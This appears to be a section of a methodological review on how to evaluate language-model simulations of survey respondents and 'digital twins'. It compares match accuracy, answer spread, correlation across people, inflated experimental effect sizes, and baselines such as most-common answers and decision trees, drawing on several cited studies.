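Comparing simulations is riskier when their answers vary by different amounts between runs. Park and colleagues built their first simulations with GPT-4o, which changed about one answer in five when rerun, about as often as people do.

| Persona | GPT-4o accuracy | Opus 5.5 accuracy | GPT-4o spread | Opus 5.5 spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 56.2% | 60.4% | 0.94 | 0.70 |
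| Interview | 65.6% | 69.4% | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Interview and survey answers | 68.3% | 72.8% | 0.91 | 0.87 |

With every persona, Claude Opus 5.5 was about four points more accurate, but its answers were less varied. It also exaggerated experimental effects more. With the interview persona, its effects were typically 5.2 times as large as participants', compared with 3.3 times for GPT-4o. Choosing the more accurate model would therefore be a mistake for someone who mainly needs realistic variety or effect sizes. (The prompts differed as well, so the models may not be the only cause.)

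Richer personas don't always improve both measures. Adding the interview and survey answers to GPT-4o's prompt raised its accuracy by 12 points but slightly reduced its spread.

However, a realistic spread of answers is only weak evidence that a simulation is faithful. Some of GPT-4o's variety was random variation between runs, which doesn't necessarily match unusual answers to the right people. Noise can also make a simulation look better on other measures. Simulations based on short self-descriptions had the lowest accuracy and the narrowest spread of the five Opus personas, yet the correlations between their answers averaged 0.18, closer to the human 0.12 than those of any other persona. Park and colleagues attribute this to noise, which weakens every correlation. These simulations did worst when they compared the joint distribution of answers to each pair of questions with the human one.

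### Always giving the most common answer

The demographic simulation has a match accuracy of 60.4%, barely better than the 59.3% from giving every participant the sample's most common answer. But giving everyone the same answer would produce no spread, while the demographic simulation has 70% of the human spread.

A researcher planning the study in 2024 could have used the most common answers in the public 2022 General Social Survey as predictions. On the 132 questions that allow this comparison, those predictions matched 56.3% of participants' answers, while the combined simulation matched 71.8%. The combined simulation was better at predicting individual participants' answers, but the 2022 survey was better at estimating the share of participants who gave each answer. The average total variation distance from the participants' answer distributions was 0.071 for the survey, 0.106 for the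 combined simulation and 0.244 for the demographic simulation.

Some compression comes from giving a single best guess for each answer, whatever kind of model is used. Park and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model, gradient-boosted decision trees, to predict each answer from the participant's demographic facts and other survey answers. It matched 72.6% of answers, about as many as the combined simulation, and its answers had 0.85 times the spread of people's answers. The correlations between its answers were 1.45 times as strong as those between people's answers, compared with 1.74 times for the combined simulation. So the language model adds some distortion, but much of the distortion would remain with any predictor that always gives the most likely answer.

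### A lower error from giving everyone the same answer

The fine-tuned model achieved a lower average error than the combined simulation in the economic games (0.24 against 0.29, on a scale from 0 to 1) by giving nearly everyone the same answer. Predicting the sample's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21, so the fine-tuned model seems to have closed more than half of the gap between the error from predicting the average and participants' own inconsistency. The version trained only on demographic facts gave every participant the same answer in each of the five games and still had an error of 0.25.

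In the prisoner's dilemma, 64% of participants cooperated. A model that predicts cooperation for everyone is wrong about 36% of them. A model that predicts cooperation for a randomly chosen 64% matches the overall cooperation rate, but it is wrong about 0.64 × 0.36 + 0.36 × 0.64 = 46% of participants, so its accuracy is ten points lower.

The prompted simulations followed this pattern. With demographic personas, 98% of simulated players cooperated, and the error was 0.37. With interviews, 75% cooperated, which is much closer to the human figure, but the error was 0.40. The difference in error is small enough to be due to chance, though it is about the size expected from the arithmetic.

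The fine-tuned model's averages weren't especially good either. In the trust game, it sent an average of 90% of its money to the other player, while people sent 68% and the combined simulation sent 52%. Average error is lower for predictions near the median choice, and when many people choose the maximum, the median can be well above the mean.

None of the prompted simulations reliably predicted which participants would be more generous. Within each game, the combined simulation's choices correlated with participants' choices no better than the interview-based simulation's did (0.11 on average), and the demographic simulation's choices correlated at only 0.04.

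Richer personas reduced every distortion except hyper-rationality, but this exception depends on how Park and colleagues defined hyper-rationality. They count a deviation from people's choices only if it is in the direction that earns more money. Cooperating too often therefore doesn't count against the demographic simulation, so the improvement in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't show up in their measure. When deviations in either direction are counted, the combined persona closed 42% of the gap, almost all of it in that game.

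### Experimental effects that are too large

Variance compression causes a practical problem when researchers use simulations to plan experiments, because it inflates effect sizes. Researchers usually express effect size as Cohen's d, the difference between the means of two conditions divided by the standard deviation of answers within them. If a treatment raises people's ratings by one point and those ratings have a standard deviation of 2, d is 0.5. If the simulated ratings also rise by one point but have a standard deviation of 0.5, d is 2.

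The most extreme case was an experiment on whether having power makes people less trusting. All 513 demographic simulations in one condition chose the same option, and only one of the 539 in the other condition did. The resulting effect size (d) was 32, compared with 0.33 among human participants. Across the four experiments with a clear human effect, Park and colleagues attribute 54% of the demographic simulation's inflation and 37% of the combined simulation's to the narrow spread of responses. They attribute the rest to overly large differences between conditions.

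An experimenter needs fewer people to detect a larger effect. A researcher would need 145 people per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the human effect in the trust experiment. The combined simulation's effect implies that eight would be enough, but an experiment of that size would detect the human effect only about one time in ten.

The simulations were much better at showing which effects were larger. Across the five experiments, the combined simulation's effect sizes correlated with participants' at 0.92, though five is a very small sample. A researcher could reasonably use such a simulation to choose which treatment to test first, but not to decide how many people to recruit.

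### Accurate twins that correlate weakly with people

The widest gap between two measures of individual fidelity comes from *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). Altogether, 1,784 people from the *Twin-2K-500* panel took part in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes on subjects such as privacy, hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. Each person's digital twin, a language model given their answers to more than 500 earlier questions, answered the same questions.

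| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None (language model's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here gives partial credit for near misses, as in the original *Twin-2K-500* test. The model scored 75%, but it scored almost as high without any information about the person. The correlation, calculated across people for each outcome, measures whether people who give higher answers have twins that also give higher answers. Peng and colleagues describe 0.20 as comparable to the correlation between height and intelligence.

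Both results can hold because people's answers are often close together. Suppose a third of people answer 3 on a seven-point scale, a third 4 and a third 5. Predicting 4 for everyone misses by two-thirds of a point on average, which counts as 89% accuracy, although it captures no differences between people. The twins' answers were somewhat like this, varying less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

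Conversely, correlation can improve while accuracy doesn't. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic model predicts 3 for both, while a twin-based model predicts 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point for each person, but the twin-based model correctly identifies who feels less in control. On the actual question, adding the earlier answers raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 but accuracy only from 0.89 to 0.91.

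People's inconsistency explains only part of the twins' low correlations. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) tested this in *Item-Mean Surrogates* by splitting each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. In *Twin-2K-500*, where people answered some questions twice, 61% of the variance in the deviations was stable over about four weeks, but the model's predictions accounted for only 5%. Most of the variance it missed therefore came from lasting differences in how people answered, which a better simulation could in principle have predicted.

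Ahn and colleagues also compared language models on four datasets with a baseline that predicted each person's answer as the average of the other participants' answers. The baseline was more accurate on all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale.

Making the distribution of simulated answers more like the human one does not necessarily improve predictions of individuals' answers. Ahn and colleagues examined a twin model that its developers had fine-tuned on human answers. Its typical spread on the new studies had risen from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the variance it explained in how particular people deviated on particular questions had fallen from 4.3% to 1.7%. When Zhang and Ma adjusted simulated personality ratings so that their overall distribution matched the human one, the correlations with individuals' answers also consistently fell.

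In the study by Park and colleagues, fine-tuning improved both the spread and individual accuracy on the survey questions. Their result probably differs from the twin model's because they trained their model on other participants' answers to the same questions it had to predict, while the twin model was tested on new questions.

### When match accuracy is the right test

Match accuracy works well for stable facts. If someone would give the same answer every time, the recorded answer gives their whole response distribution, and a faithful simulator should match it. In the GPT-4o analysis, the interview-based simulation gave the right astrological sign for 90% of participants, whose dates of birth the interviewer had asked for. Giving the same sign for everyone would have been right for only about 10%.

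A high score on another question means much less. The same simulation matched 94% of participants' answers about whether a police officer may strike someone for using obscene language, but the correlation between its answers and theirs was −0.01. Presumably almost everyone said no, and the model could not identify the few who said yes.

Match accuracy also suits decisions that need only one best guess per person, such as which answer an online form should fill in for a returning customer.

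Many decisions depend on ranking people, which makes correlation across people more relevant than accuracy. For example, a campaign that can phone only a tenth of its supporters needs to know who is most likely to donate. If predictions and outcomes have bell-shaped distributions and a correlation of 0.20, the tenth of supporters with the highest predictions would average about 0.35 standard deviations above the mean outcome. With perfect predictions, the selected tenth would average 1.75 standard deviations above it.

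A company choosing which group of customers to target needs accurate estimates of the differences between groups. Chen and colleagues found that their models exaggerated these differences two- to fourfold and would have led to targeting the wrong group in half of the American cases.

Finally, match accuracy can show how much a persona adds, as long as the model, questions and method of choosing an answer stay the same. In the study by Park and colleagues, the interview added 10.1 points over predicting the most common answer, and the combined persona added 13.5. The comparison is fairest with top-option scores, because a change in how much the model's answers vary could otherwise be mistaken for a change in how much information it has about the person.

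The right baseline depends on the claim a researcher wants to make. These are the figures for the same 150 questions.

| Baseline | Match accuracy | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | The model knows something about how people answer |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | The persona tells the model something about the individual |
| Demographic simulation | 60.4% | The richer persona adds to the demographic facts |
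| Decision trees trained on 200 people's answers to the question | 69.8% | The simulation is worth more than a small survey |
| Decision trees trained on about 840 people's answers | 72.6% | The simulation is worth more than a large survey |

The simulation given each participant's other survey answers, which scored 69.3%, is the closest comparison to the decision trees because they had those answers too. This simulation did about as well as a conventional model trained on 200 real responses to each question. In the digital-twin study, a twin was equivalent to about 180 responses by correlation but only about 75 by accuracy.

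A researcher can also check whether the persona matters by scoring each simulation against someone else's answers. When Ahn and colleagues did this with the digital twins, the variance explained in people's deviations fell from 4.4% to almost nothing, so the twins' predictions, though weak, were specific to the people they simulated.

Researchers should report participants' retest agreement alongside these baselines as a guide to how variable the answers are, though a simulation can exceed it. If the simulated answers will also stand in for a sample, researchers need to report the spread of those answers and their distance from the human distribution. A useful baseline for that distance is an earlier survey, if one exists, or the human answers pooled over all conditions, which Moon and colleagues used in the noodle experiment.
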